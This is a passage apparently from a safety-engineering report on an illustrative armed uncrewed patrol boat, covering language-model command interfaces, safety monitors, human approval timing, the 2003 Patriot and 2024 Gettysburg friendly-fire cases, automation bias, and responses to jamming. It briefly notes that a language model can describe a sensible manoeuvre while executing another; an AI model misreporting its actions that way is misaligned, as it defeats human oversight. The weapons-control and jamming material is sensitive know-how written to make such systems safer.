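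Yu and colleagues argue that such a system must reject dangerous instructions and carry out safe ones, and that its safety case should cover both. They listed the effects of good and bad instructions in each of nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. Their example is a single system in a simulator, so it shows how to organise the safety argument but not that any vehicle satisfies it.

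On the example boat, a monitor solves part of the problem. If the supervisor types "get closer to that trawler" and the language model misinterprets "closer", the monitor will still keep the boat at a safe distance, but it can't check whether the boat is approaching the right trawler. The system's own explanation isn't reliable evidence either, because a model can describe a sensible manoeuvre and carry out a different one. Guan and colleagues list the connection between language and action among the field's open problems.

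A safer design has the language model translate the instruction into one of a short list of orders, such as "follow track 12 at 200 m". The supervisor confirms the order, and an ordinary planner carries it out. The language model should have no connection to the gun. An order to stop should bypass the language model, because wrongly rejecting a stop is as dangerous as wrongly accepting an order to advance.

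### When safe boats endanger each other

A monitor that works for one boat can fail when there are two. Suppose two of the example boats approach each other head-on at 15 m/s, and each monitor treats the other boat as a drifting craft. Each boat begins to stop only when the gap is 255 m. Together they need 510 m, so they collide while each is still moving at about 11 m/s, even though both monitors followed their rule correctly.

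If each monitor instead assumes that the other boat will continue at full speed, it must start braking its own boat at 735 m. That prevents the collision, but several boats in one harbour would then keep forcing each other to stop. If the boats exchange plans and each can rely on the other to brake, 510 m is enough.

Turns can conflict too. The international collision regulations require two powered vessels meeting head-on to turn to starboard, so that they pass on each other's port side. If one boat's monitor steers it to port because it detects more open water there, while the other boat follows the rule, both turn into the same water. Either turn would have been safe if the other boat had held its course.

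One remedy builds on gatekeeper by having each boat broadcast the backup path it has committed to. A boat may adopt a new plan only if the new backup path stays clear of every other boat's. Otherwise it keeps its old plan, whose backup path was clear when adopted and has stayed clear because the other boats follow the same rule. The boats also need a way to settle which goes first when two choose new plans at once, and a fallback for when the radio link fails. The scheme doesn't cover fishing boats, which broadcast no plans.

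There is no accepted general method for larger teams, and Agrawal says interactions between multi-agent systems need better tools. Even for crewed fighters, Lockheed Martin and the US government have combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance in a system that an undated AFRL article describes as still near transition into service. Until someone demonstrates a general method at sea, the simplest protection for the example boats is to give each its own patrol area, with a gap of at least 510 m between neighbouring areas.

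## Design human oversight that can work in the time available

A safety monitor can check distances and speeds, but it can't determine whether the crew of an approaching speedboat means to attack. For the example boat, the supervisor ashore has to make that judgement, and may have half a minute to do it. Whether the supervisor is a real safeguard depends largely on what the designers provide to help them decide in that time.

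### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A person can approve each action before a machine takes it, which engineers call being "in the loop". A person "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it. People can also set limits in advance on where, when and against what the machine may act, and then leave it to work within them.

| Form of oversight | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Time needed |
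|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the target is, what the evidence is, and who is nearby | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence | Enough to weigh the evidence for every request, including requests that arrive together |
| Supervising with a power to stop | What the machine is about to do, and what a mistake would look like | Halt an action that has already begun | Enough to notice a mistake unprompted and get the order through before it does harm |
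| Setting limits in advance | How the machine behaves in the expected conditions, and who else will be there | Restrict the area, duration and types of target, and cancel the task | Hours beforehand, plus a chance to revise the limits if conditions change |

The example boat uses all three, since the supervisor approves targets and can order a stop, and the local commander sets the patrol area.

If the supervisor is distracted, a weapon that needs approval won't fire, but one that the supervisor can only stop will. The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work either way. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, adds that with a poorly trained crew, an automated system is fully automatic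 in practice, whichever mode is selected.

### Two phrases as design requirements

British policy calls for "meaningful human control" and American policy for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase is specific enough for an engineer to design from. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) partly fills this gap by requiring a project to state, for every agreed context of use, where people are involved and who is responsible, and to re-examine this when the context changes. For example, supervising one boat by day and four at night would be two contexts, even with the same supervisor, and the project would have to justify both.

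For the example boat, the team could turn the two phrases into requirements that someone can test (all figures for the boat in this section are illustrative):

- **Control:** The supervisor shall receive live video with every request to fire, and at least 30 seconds to answer.
- **Control:** The gun shall not fire without an approval, and the supervisor shall be able to withdraw it until the moment of firing.
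- **Judgment:** Before the boat sails, the commander shall see the identification error rates for the forecast conditions, and set the area, hours and types of target to match.

Hawley's experience supports the complaint that such phrases are too vague. For about 20 years, air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. He saw the requirement have little effect on their design, and says officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The newer phrases could have just as little effect, since neither comes with a minimum time or a maximum error rate.

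These phrases can also be too strict. If "control" means that a person approves every shot, it rules out defending a base against a salvo of ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly. Hawley accepts a high level of automation in that case and warns that operators who stay too closely involved could be overwhelmed. "Judgment" avoids this problem because a commander can exercise it beforehand, but then a decision made in the morning could justify firing that afternoon at a boat nobody has looked at. Both phrases become more useful once a project team attaches numbers to them and specifies which kinds of target each number covers.

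### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The units were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

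The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

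The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms.

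*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't engage until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused a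 launch. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command described the event differently, in a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and concluded that it was itself under attack. Each report made the other stations more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. The accounts differ on whether the track was false from the start and whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command is right, the agreement between the three stations was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were all using the same kind of system.

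The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units watching them, even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. The board found that the "largely automatic" operating protocol, the displays and the software were a poor match for these conditions. The main encrypted IFF system had also performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

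US units made 11 engagements in all, so the two friendly aircraft were 18% of them. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem back many years. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but developers didn't fully fix this and operators' training never included the warnings. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other air traffic had weakened.

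### What changed, and what happened again

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley points out that the order effectively made Patriot unusable, because there is often no time to ask permission before intercepting one.

The Army later made longer-lasting changes, giving battalion command posts satellite radio and improving the software that identifies and classifies aircraft, according to its statement *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

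These measures were sensible but didn't solve the problem. Hawley reported that mistaken shootdowns were still far too common in a later test of the revised software. In 2017 he wrote that they still happened when tests departed from the script, and that training hadn't become much longer.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and wrongly believed that IFF and the data link were working. The ship's screens labelled the jets "unknown", and the crew took them for enemy missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had come on duty without knowing about the IFF fault.

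The power to stop didn't help much either. Seck writes that after the first report that something was wrong, almost five minutes passed without the battle watch captain ordering a cease-fire. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" as causes, meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough.

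Misidentification remains a problem. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December. It isn't yet clear whether automation played a part in the F-16's loss.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,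 but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to identify aircraft with help from either a person or an algorithm, and varied how competent that adviser sounded. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If that pattern holds for boat supervisors, a one-day introduction to AI could leave them more trusting than no course would. But the study compared different people, so it can't show how a course would change any one person's trust.

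In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on future officers. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

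That is encouraging, and West Point's training in technology and decision-making may be the reason. But the public answered at least 22 months before the cadets, and many people gained experience with AI in between, which may explain part of the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 2023 study used the public partly because its researchers saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently, and this result weakens that assumption.

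Neither experiment closely resembles combat. The survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, nobody's life depended on the answer, and they had not been watching a quiet screen for hours beforehand. Testing participants alone at a screen also can't reproduce how two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's mistake. Official inquiries examine real combat, but mostly the cases that went wrong, and with hindsight. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists and varies with background, but their error rates shouldn't be used in a safety calculation for a boat.

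Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better detector on the example boat could therefore make the supervisor worse at catching its remaining mistakes, so the team can't assume that the supervisor's miss rate will stay the same after an upgrade.

Evidence on workload is harder to apply because the two surveys didn't test several urgent demands arriving at once. They therefore can't show how many boats one person can supervise, but a project can at least start by calculating the expected workload.

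### Thirty seconds for one decision

Suppose a speedboat is closing on the example boat at 20 m/s. At 800 m the boat asks the supervisor whether the gun may fire, and it needs the answer by the time the speedboat is 200 m away. The speedboat covers those 600 m in 30 seconds. If a second speedboat triggers a request at the same moment, the supervisor has to deal with the two in turn:

| Step | Duration | First request, time elapsed | Second request, time elapsed |
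|---|---|---|---|
| Video and data reach the shore | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| The supervisor finishes the other request | n/a | n/a | 25 s |
| The supervisor switches attention | 5 s | 7 s | 30 s |
| The supervisor judges the evidence | 14 s | 21 s | 44 s |
| The supervisor enters the command | 4 s | 25 s | 48 s |
| The command reaches the boat | 2 s | 27 s | 50 s |

The first answer arrives three seconds before its deadline. The second answer arrives 20 seconds after its deadline, and 10 seconds after the second speedboat has reached the patrol boat.

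Even the first answer may come too late. If 27 seconds is an average, and individual times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five seconds, about 27% of answers will miss the deadline. A timely answer also depends on the boat detecting the speedboat at 800 m. If the boat first detects a low wooden craft at 300 m, closing at the same speed, only five seconds remain, which is too short for any supervisor to make a considered decision.

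The supervisor could meet the deadline for both requests by spending three seconds judging each one instead of 14. The answers would then arrive after 16 and 28 seconds. But three seconds is barely enough to read the label on the screen, so the supervisor would mostly be repeating the software's assessment. The boat's logs would still record every request as answered on time, so the oversight would look perfect. A project that measures only response times will push its supervisors towards rushed judgements.

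### Limits on boats and ways to gain time

Each additional simultaneous request takes another 23 seconds, during which a craft closing at 20 m/s covers 460 m. The boat therefore has to ask earlier:

| Requests at the same moment | Time until the last answer arrives | Distance at which the boat must ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 s | 740 m |
| 2 | 50 s | 1,200 m |
| 3 | 73 s | 1,660 m |

The operating domain allows patrols in visibility as low as 1,000 m, when the supervisor couldn't see a craft at 1,200 m on the cameras. The team can either require better visibility whenever the gun is in use or accept that one supervisor can handle only one request at a time.

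The number of boats one person supervises should depend on the worst plausible attack, not the average rate of requests. Suppose one person supervises four boats, and each makes requests at random, on average once every two hours. If the supervisor misses any request that starts less than 20 seconds after another boat's, they will miss about 1 in 120, or one every 60 hours. A manager might accept that, but an attacker will deliberately send two craft at once. This suggests a limit of one armed boat per supervisor, with a second person ready to take over another request. The limit helps but doesn't remove the problem, because two craft can also attack a single boat.

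The boat can gain time by moving away. If it is lying still when the speedboat approaches at 20 m/s, moving away at 10 m/s halves the closing speed and extends the 30 seconds to 60. Both answers then arrive in time, although turning and speeding up will use some of the extra time. Moving away is still better than waiting in place for an answer, but it works only with open water behind the boat, and an attacker may be able to speed up too.

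### What happens when no answer comes

The designers must decide what the system does if the supervisor doesn't answer before the deadline. In that case the gun does not fire, but the boat still acts by itself to avoid a collision. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 300 m during a one-second delay and a 14-second turn, so the boat must begin turning while the supervisor is still considering the request to fire. The two functions therefore need separate deadlines, and neither should wait for the other.

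Holding fire isn't a safe default for a weapon that protects a ship's crew from missiles. The commander could allow it to fire automatically, but only at objects that approach faster than any crewed aircraft or boat in the area. If no such limit separates the threats from everyone else, the weapon isn't suitable for automatic use there.

Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss also shows how a safeguard can mislead operators. The tactical director understood "ready" to mean preparation, but in automatic mode it led to a launch. On the example boat, preparing the gun and authorising fire should be separate commands with separate controls, and the mode should not change what either command does. The screen should also show the current mode beside the controls, because operators may forget it under pressure.

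### Showing what the system doesn't know

A label such as "missile" or "hostile" hides the evidence behind it. A missing reply to an IFF signal can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or missing codes, but the Patriot display showed the label "anti-radiation missile". Besides raw video and radar, the example boat's screen should show which sensors are working and at least one innocent explanation of the same data. It should count two reports from the same camera or software as one.

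Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose a related design for drones that search for people in emergencies. A drone acts by itself when its vision software is reliable in the current conditions. Otherwise it asks the operator, who can confirm or reject its detection or request more images. If several drones ask at once, the system ranks the requests by priority, and the waiting drones make their best guess until the operator can review it. The researchers had not built the full system when they described it.

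For the patrol boat, the option to ask for more images is valuable, but a request made at 800 m doesn't leave enough time to use it. A best guess is acceptable when a drone starts following a log by mistake, because the operator can correct it later, but it isn't acceptable for firing a gun, because the operator can't undo a shot.

Everything on the screen takes time to read, so more detail isn't always better. The team should test layouts with real supervisors under a 30-second time limit, and keep an item only if it helps them catch mistakes.

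### Rehearsing refusals and counting errors caught

Supervisors who see only genuine threats in training learn to approve requests to engage. Their training should include many requests they ought to refuse, such as one to engage a yacht with a broken transponder or a fishing boat racing home ahead of a storm. They should also practise ordering a stop to an engagement that has already begun, which the Gettysburg's strike group was slow to do. Supervisors who refuse in good faith and turn out to be wrong shouldn't be punished, because others will then approve requests to avoid the same punishment.

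A draft UN text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, asks states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". A navy can show that it has done so only by measuring the bias. The overall share of correct decisions by supervisors is a misleading measure. In the earlier example of a classifier that is right 99% of the time, about ten of every eleven flagged craft were civilian, so a supervisor who refused every request would be right 91% of the time but would never stop an attack. The project needs to measure separately how often supervisors refuse wrong requests and how often they approve requests against genuine threats.

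Real mistakes are too rare to provide these figures quickly, so the team can insert simulated requests into ordinary watches, with the gun disconnected from the test. If a supervisor refuses 29 wrong requests in a row, the team can be 95% confident that the supervisor misses no more than 1 in 10 wrong requests of that kind. At two tests a watch, this takes 15 watches. Supervisors may learn to recognise the tests, in which case the results would overstate how well they catch real mistakes. A test must never cover up a real alarm. The team should repeat the measurement after every major update.

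### Is a person worth the delay?

The case against human approval is strong. In the 27 seconds that approval takes, a speedboat comes 540 m closer. People on the Vincennes misread correct information, and people on the Gettysburg turned "unknown" into "missile" by themselves. Against ballistic missiles, Patriot's automation did what no crew could have done by hand. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places the main danger in how people use and over-rely on machines, rather than in autonomy itself. Adding a person to every decision could therefore add another source of error.

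Whether approval helps depends heavily on how many harmless craft are around. Return to the classifier, which flagged 99 hostile craft and 999 civilian ones. Suppose a supervisor with good video wrongly approves 1 in 10 of the civilian craft and wrongly refuses 1 in 10 of the hostile ones:

| Who decides | Civilian craft attacked | Flagged hostile craft let through |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 999 | 0 |
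| Supervisor who examines the evidence | about 100 | about 10 |
| Supervisor who approves 9 in 10 of all requests | about 899 | about 10 |

A supervisor who examines the evidence prevents about 900 wrongful attacks but lets ten attackers through. One who mostly trusts the label also lets ten through and prevents only 100 wrongful attacks. In a harbour, even the better result is unacceptable without further evidence about each craft. In a missile attack on a ship far from other traffic, nearly every alarm might be genuine, and the same supervisor would mainly add delay.

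The other argument for approval is that someone must answer for a death. Under British policy, people remain responsible for the use of AI, but responsibility doesn't rest only with the operator or the duty holder. According to Hawley, an Army board in the F/A-18 case recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. A person with too little time and a misleading label can be blamed for a decision without having had a real chance to make a different one.

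If people can't exercise judgement at the moment of firing, responsibility has to rest with those who set the limits and approved the design. In *Autonomy is the answer, but what was the question?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) propose adding a third category for autonomous systems, "safe to operate itself safely", to the British duty holder's "safe to operate" and "operate safely". They expect some systems will never qualify. Their work is preliminary, but under this category someone would at least have to answer for the machine's own decisions before it goes to sea.

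A person should approve every shot the example boat takes at a craft that may have people aboard. If the supervisor can't have a full 27 seconds with live video, the boat should hold fire and move away. Against drones, the commander can set limits in advance and rely on being able to stop the boat from firing, provided tests have shown how often the software mistakes something else for a drone.

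## Plan for jamming, deception and lost communications

The example boat may fire only with a supervisor's approval, which it receives by radio. An opponent can jam the radio by transmitting noise that overwhelms its signal, or spoof a receiver or sensor by sending it a false signal that it processes as real.

Jamming lets an opponent make a rare combination of events common, just as they can make late detection in glare the usual case. Suppose the boat's radio link fails by chance for one minute in every 200 hours (all figures for the boat in this section are illustrative). If attacks came at random times, about 1 in 12,000 would begin while the link was down, and a reviewer might reasonably ignore that risk. But an opponent who jams the link first will produce that combination in nearly every attack.

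### One hazard list for accidents and attacks

The British Ministry of Defence requires a hazard analysis that covers both safety and security, which engineers often analyse separately. It also recommends that risk analyses consider how people and things around the system will behave in benign and in adversarial conditions. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons goes some way towards combining safety and security by including jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply chain infiltration in its definition of "failure", alongside coding errors and human mistakes. A contractor therefore can't leave a spoofed position out of the safety case on the grounds that an enemy caused it.

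For the example boat, the team can keep the hazard list from its STPA and look for both accidental and deliberate causes of each unsafe command. The team assigns a probability to each accidental cause. For each deliberate cause, it records what the opponent would need, which safeguards would still work, and how often those safeguards fail during an attack.

A joint list also shows where safety and security conflict, such as when mismatched keys block a genuine order to stop. One compromise is to require authentication for stop orders sent by radio, but to fit a stop button on the hull that works without it, for people towing or refuelling the boat. An opponent could press the button too, but anyone close enough to do that could already do more serious harm.

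The team can group attacks by their effect on safety, whatever technique the opponent uses:

| Effect | What could happen on the boat | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False position | It enters a ferry lane or shallow water while its geofence shows it inside the patrol area | Radar fixes on charted landmarks |
| Hidden object | It holds its course towards a craft | The monitor's separate radar |
| Invented object | It stops suddenly, leaves its station or asks to fire at nothing | Confirmation by a second type of sensor |
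| Lost link | No order to stop or cease fire can arrive | Behaviour agreed before the boat sails |
| False commands | It obeys an opponent | Authentication, and separate orders to arm and to fire |
| Tampered software or data | The detector ignores a certain kind of craft | Control of training data and updates, and an independent monitor |
| Capture | An opponent gains its weapon, its keys and its knowledge of patrol routes | Tamper detection, erasable keys and little stored data |

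A safeguard against a false position has to catch gradual errors, because a check that looks only for sudden jumps can miss a position that drifts by a metre every few seconds. Comparing the position with a fixed landmark limits the total error however slowly it builds up. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the drones' computers compare roads, rivers and other features in camera images with stored satellite images. Open water has few such features, so the boat needs buoys or a coastline within radar range.

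### Four responses to a lost link

A system that loses its communications link will still do something, even if its designers planned no response. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft with no return point in its software, which would fly on out of range. A planned response can also be a bad one. When a steering cable snapped on an uncrewed sea-craft, the craft entered its preset "safe state" and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

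The boat has four possible responses, and an opponent can exploit each of them:

| Response | When it is safe | How an opponent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | In open water, away from traffic and the enemy | Jam the boat, then capture it or pass through the gap it leaves |
| Return | The boat knows its position, and the route and destination are clear | Jam it to clear the area, or wait on its route |
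| Continue without weapons | It can avoid collisions without help from ashore | Approach or board it without fear of the gun |
| Continue in full | Tests and approvals cover firing without supervision, and no civilians are near | Remove the supervisor, then present a decoy or hide among civilian craft |

Continuing in full after losing communications is the most dangerous choice because it lets the opponent decide when a person stops supervising the gun. The Department of Defense ruled this out for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms in the 2012 version of its directive, which barred them from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version drops that requirement, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits such weapons to targets an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense guide, an earlier authorisation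 should also expire after a time that suits the mission.

The rules are less clear for autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in the commentary *NOTEWORTHY* that the directive required supervised autonomous weapons to be located with people, who could shut them down by hand. The 2023 version drops that requirement, but it still exempts weapons from senior review only if an operator supervises them and can stop them. An operator cannot stop a weapon on an uncrewed boat whose link is jammed, so a team that wants its gun to keep shooting down drones after the link fails should not assume that the exemption still applies.

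Continuing without weapons is much easier to justify for the example boat. Its calculated collision rate without any help from the supervisor was 4.1 per million encounters, below the allowance of 5. That rate depends on the monitor's separate radar, and it rises to 113 per million if the jamming disables that radar too. The boat must then slow down and leave the traffic, even though either fault alone would have been tolerable.

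### How long to wait

The Department of Defense guide recommends that the system distinguish unexpected losses of communications from planned ones, and enter a safe state once an unexpected loss has lasted for a preset time. For example, if the boat loses contact for three minutes every hour as it passes behind a headland, it can carry on unarmed during those three minutes, but any longer silence would count as unexpected.

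The autonomous boat needs different time limits for its gun and its movement when communications are lost. The gun should respond to the loss within seconds, because a speedboat at 20 m/s moves 200 m in 10 seconds and may have turned away or surrendered in that time. Five minutes is more reasonable for movement, because if the autonomous boat left its station after 10 seconds, an opponent could clear the harbour approaches with short bursts of jamming.

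Two of the example boat's existing requirements conflict. The supervisor must be able to withdraw an approval until the moment of firing, but an approval stays valid through up to 10 seconds of radio silence, when no withdrawal can arrive. The shore station should renew the approval every second, and the gun should fire only if the latest renewal left the shore less than three seconds earlier. The link takes two seconds, so a withdrawal could still arrive too late, but the period in which this can happen is much shorter.

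Reconnection is also dangerous. The Department of Defense guide describes an aircraft that received an order to fire just before its link failed. When contact returns, the aircraft and its weapons should go to the planned or expected state. On the boat, that means deleting every queued order to fire and asking the supervisor to start again. The Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* said the controller also needs assurance that they have reconnected to the intended system.

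### The decision table for the example boat

More than 10 seconds of radio silence takes the boat outside its normal operating domain. Any further patrol therefore needs a reduced domain with its own evidence, which the duty holder or risk acceptance authority approves in advance. The table assumes that the boat's main job is still to watch and warn:

| What the boat detects | Movement | Gun | Before normal operation resumes |
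|---|---|---|---|
| Link silent for up to 10 s | Continue the patrol | Blocked when the last renewal is 3 s old | A new renewal arrives |
| Link silent for 10 s to 5 min | Leave any ferry lane, then patrol at up to 10 m/s | Approvals deleted, firing circuit disconnected | The supervisor checks the boat's identity, position and video |
| Link silent for more than 5 min | Go to a stored holding point, or home if the route is clear | Disconnected | The same |
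| Link and radar both disrupted | Slow to 4.7 m/s or less, leave the traffic, then hold position with lights and sound signals | Disconnected | Both work steadily for 10 min |
| Satellite position and radar fixes disagree | Slow down and steer by landmarks, compass and measured speed | Disconnected | They agree for 10 min |
| An object appears on only one type of sensor | Avoid it, but stay clear of the ferry lane | No request to fire at it | Another type of sensor confirms it or rules it out |
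| A hostile craft approaches while the link is down | Move away and sound warnings | Disconnected | The supervisor makes a new assessment |
| A command is invalid or out of order | Reject and report it, and keep to the last valid plan | Approvals deleted | The supervisor authenticates again |
| Someone boards or opens a hatch | Stop the engines and send the position | Disconnected, keys erased | People inspect the boat |

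When several rows apply at once, the boat should first disconnect the gun, then avoid a collision, then leave the traffic, and only then try to save itself. An enemy might capture a boat that follows this order. That would be a serious loss, but there is no crew aboard, and firing without a supervisor could kill a fisherman. Stopping the engines for a boarder is the most debatable entry, because it protects a sailor who has climbed aboard after a collision but also helps a thief. A commander who expects boarding parties might choose a slow return instead.

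The boats in a fleet shouldn't all respond to jamming in the same way. If jamming sends ten boats home together, one attack leaves the whole harbour unguarded, and the boats may get in each other's way at the entrance. The commander can assign different holding points and keep a crewed vessel ready to cover the unguarded area. The Department of Defense guide similarly recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission.

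### When stopping isn't safe

The guide defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk in the current mode and surroundings. For example, an armed weapon is not in a safe state during transport, but during an engagement it can be safe "except to the enemy".

An emergency stop protects a technician whose boat starts to move while under tow. But if the boat is shielding a crewed ship from attack, stopping it to protect a yacht could expose the ship. Operators who know this may hesitate to order a stop. The commander should therefore arrange the defence so that any one boat can stop without leaving the ship unprotected.

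The designers can also avoid putting every function on one switch. The example boat needs at least three separate orders:

- **Cease fire** disconnects the gun but lets the boat keep manoeuvring.
- **Stop moving** starts the safest backup manoeuvre and leaves the lights, sensors and radio on. At full speed the boat needs 255 m to stop, so it may have to turn first to avoid a swimmer 100 m ahead.
- **Shut down** cuts power to the engines and the gun. The hull button does this for people working on or beside the boat.

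In combat, operators sometimes need to keep equipment running when its protective devices would normally shut it down. For example, a ship may be lost if its radar switches itself off to avoid overheating. An override that keeps the equipment running is called a battleshort. Military equipment standards have long allowed for battleshorts, and the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2036A* defines battleshort failures and faults.

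The override is justified if stopping the engine is riskier than running it. Suppose the example boat's engine overheats while the boat is escaping an attack. If running for ten more minutes has a 1 in 50 chance of wrecking the engine, and stopping has a 1 in 5 chance of losing the boat, the override makes sense. Without an attacker, the same override gains almost nothing. An engine fire could also reach the ammunition, so the comparison has to include the risk to anyone nearby.

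For the boat, the override should apply only to devices that protect the equipment, such as the temperature cut-out. It shouldn't affect collision avoidance, approval to fire or the hull button, because those protect people who haven't agreed to the risk. A named commander should authorise it for a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes. The supervisor's screen should show when the override is on, the boat should log its use, and engineers should inspect the engine afterwards. The planner must not be able to switch the override on. Under a similar rule in the Department of Defense guide, AI shouldn't be able to subvert the safety features for arming weapons.

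### What jamming has done to drones in Ukraine

Jamming in the war in Ukraine is pushing designers strongly towards onboard autonomy. Both sides use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets in only 30% to 50% of strikes, and new pilots in as few as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80% for AI-operated drones, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

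By March 2025, developers were claiming about 80%, but front-line commanders reported mixed results, according to *Forbes* (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Jamming reportedly still brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described both sides as racing to develop drones that could bypass jamming and rely less on operators.

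That judgement is now partly out of date. Axe (2026) reports that AI guidance for the last part of the flight spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to fixed-wing drones that strike supply convoys in 2026 (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). The software can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. One pilot described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said it would have been impossible without such guidance (Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)). Ukraine has also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, according to a New York Times article that JL (2026) reposted.

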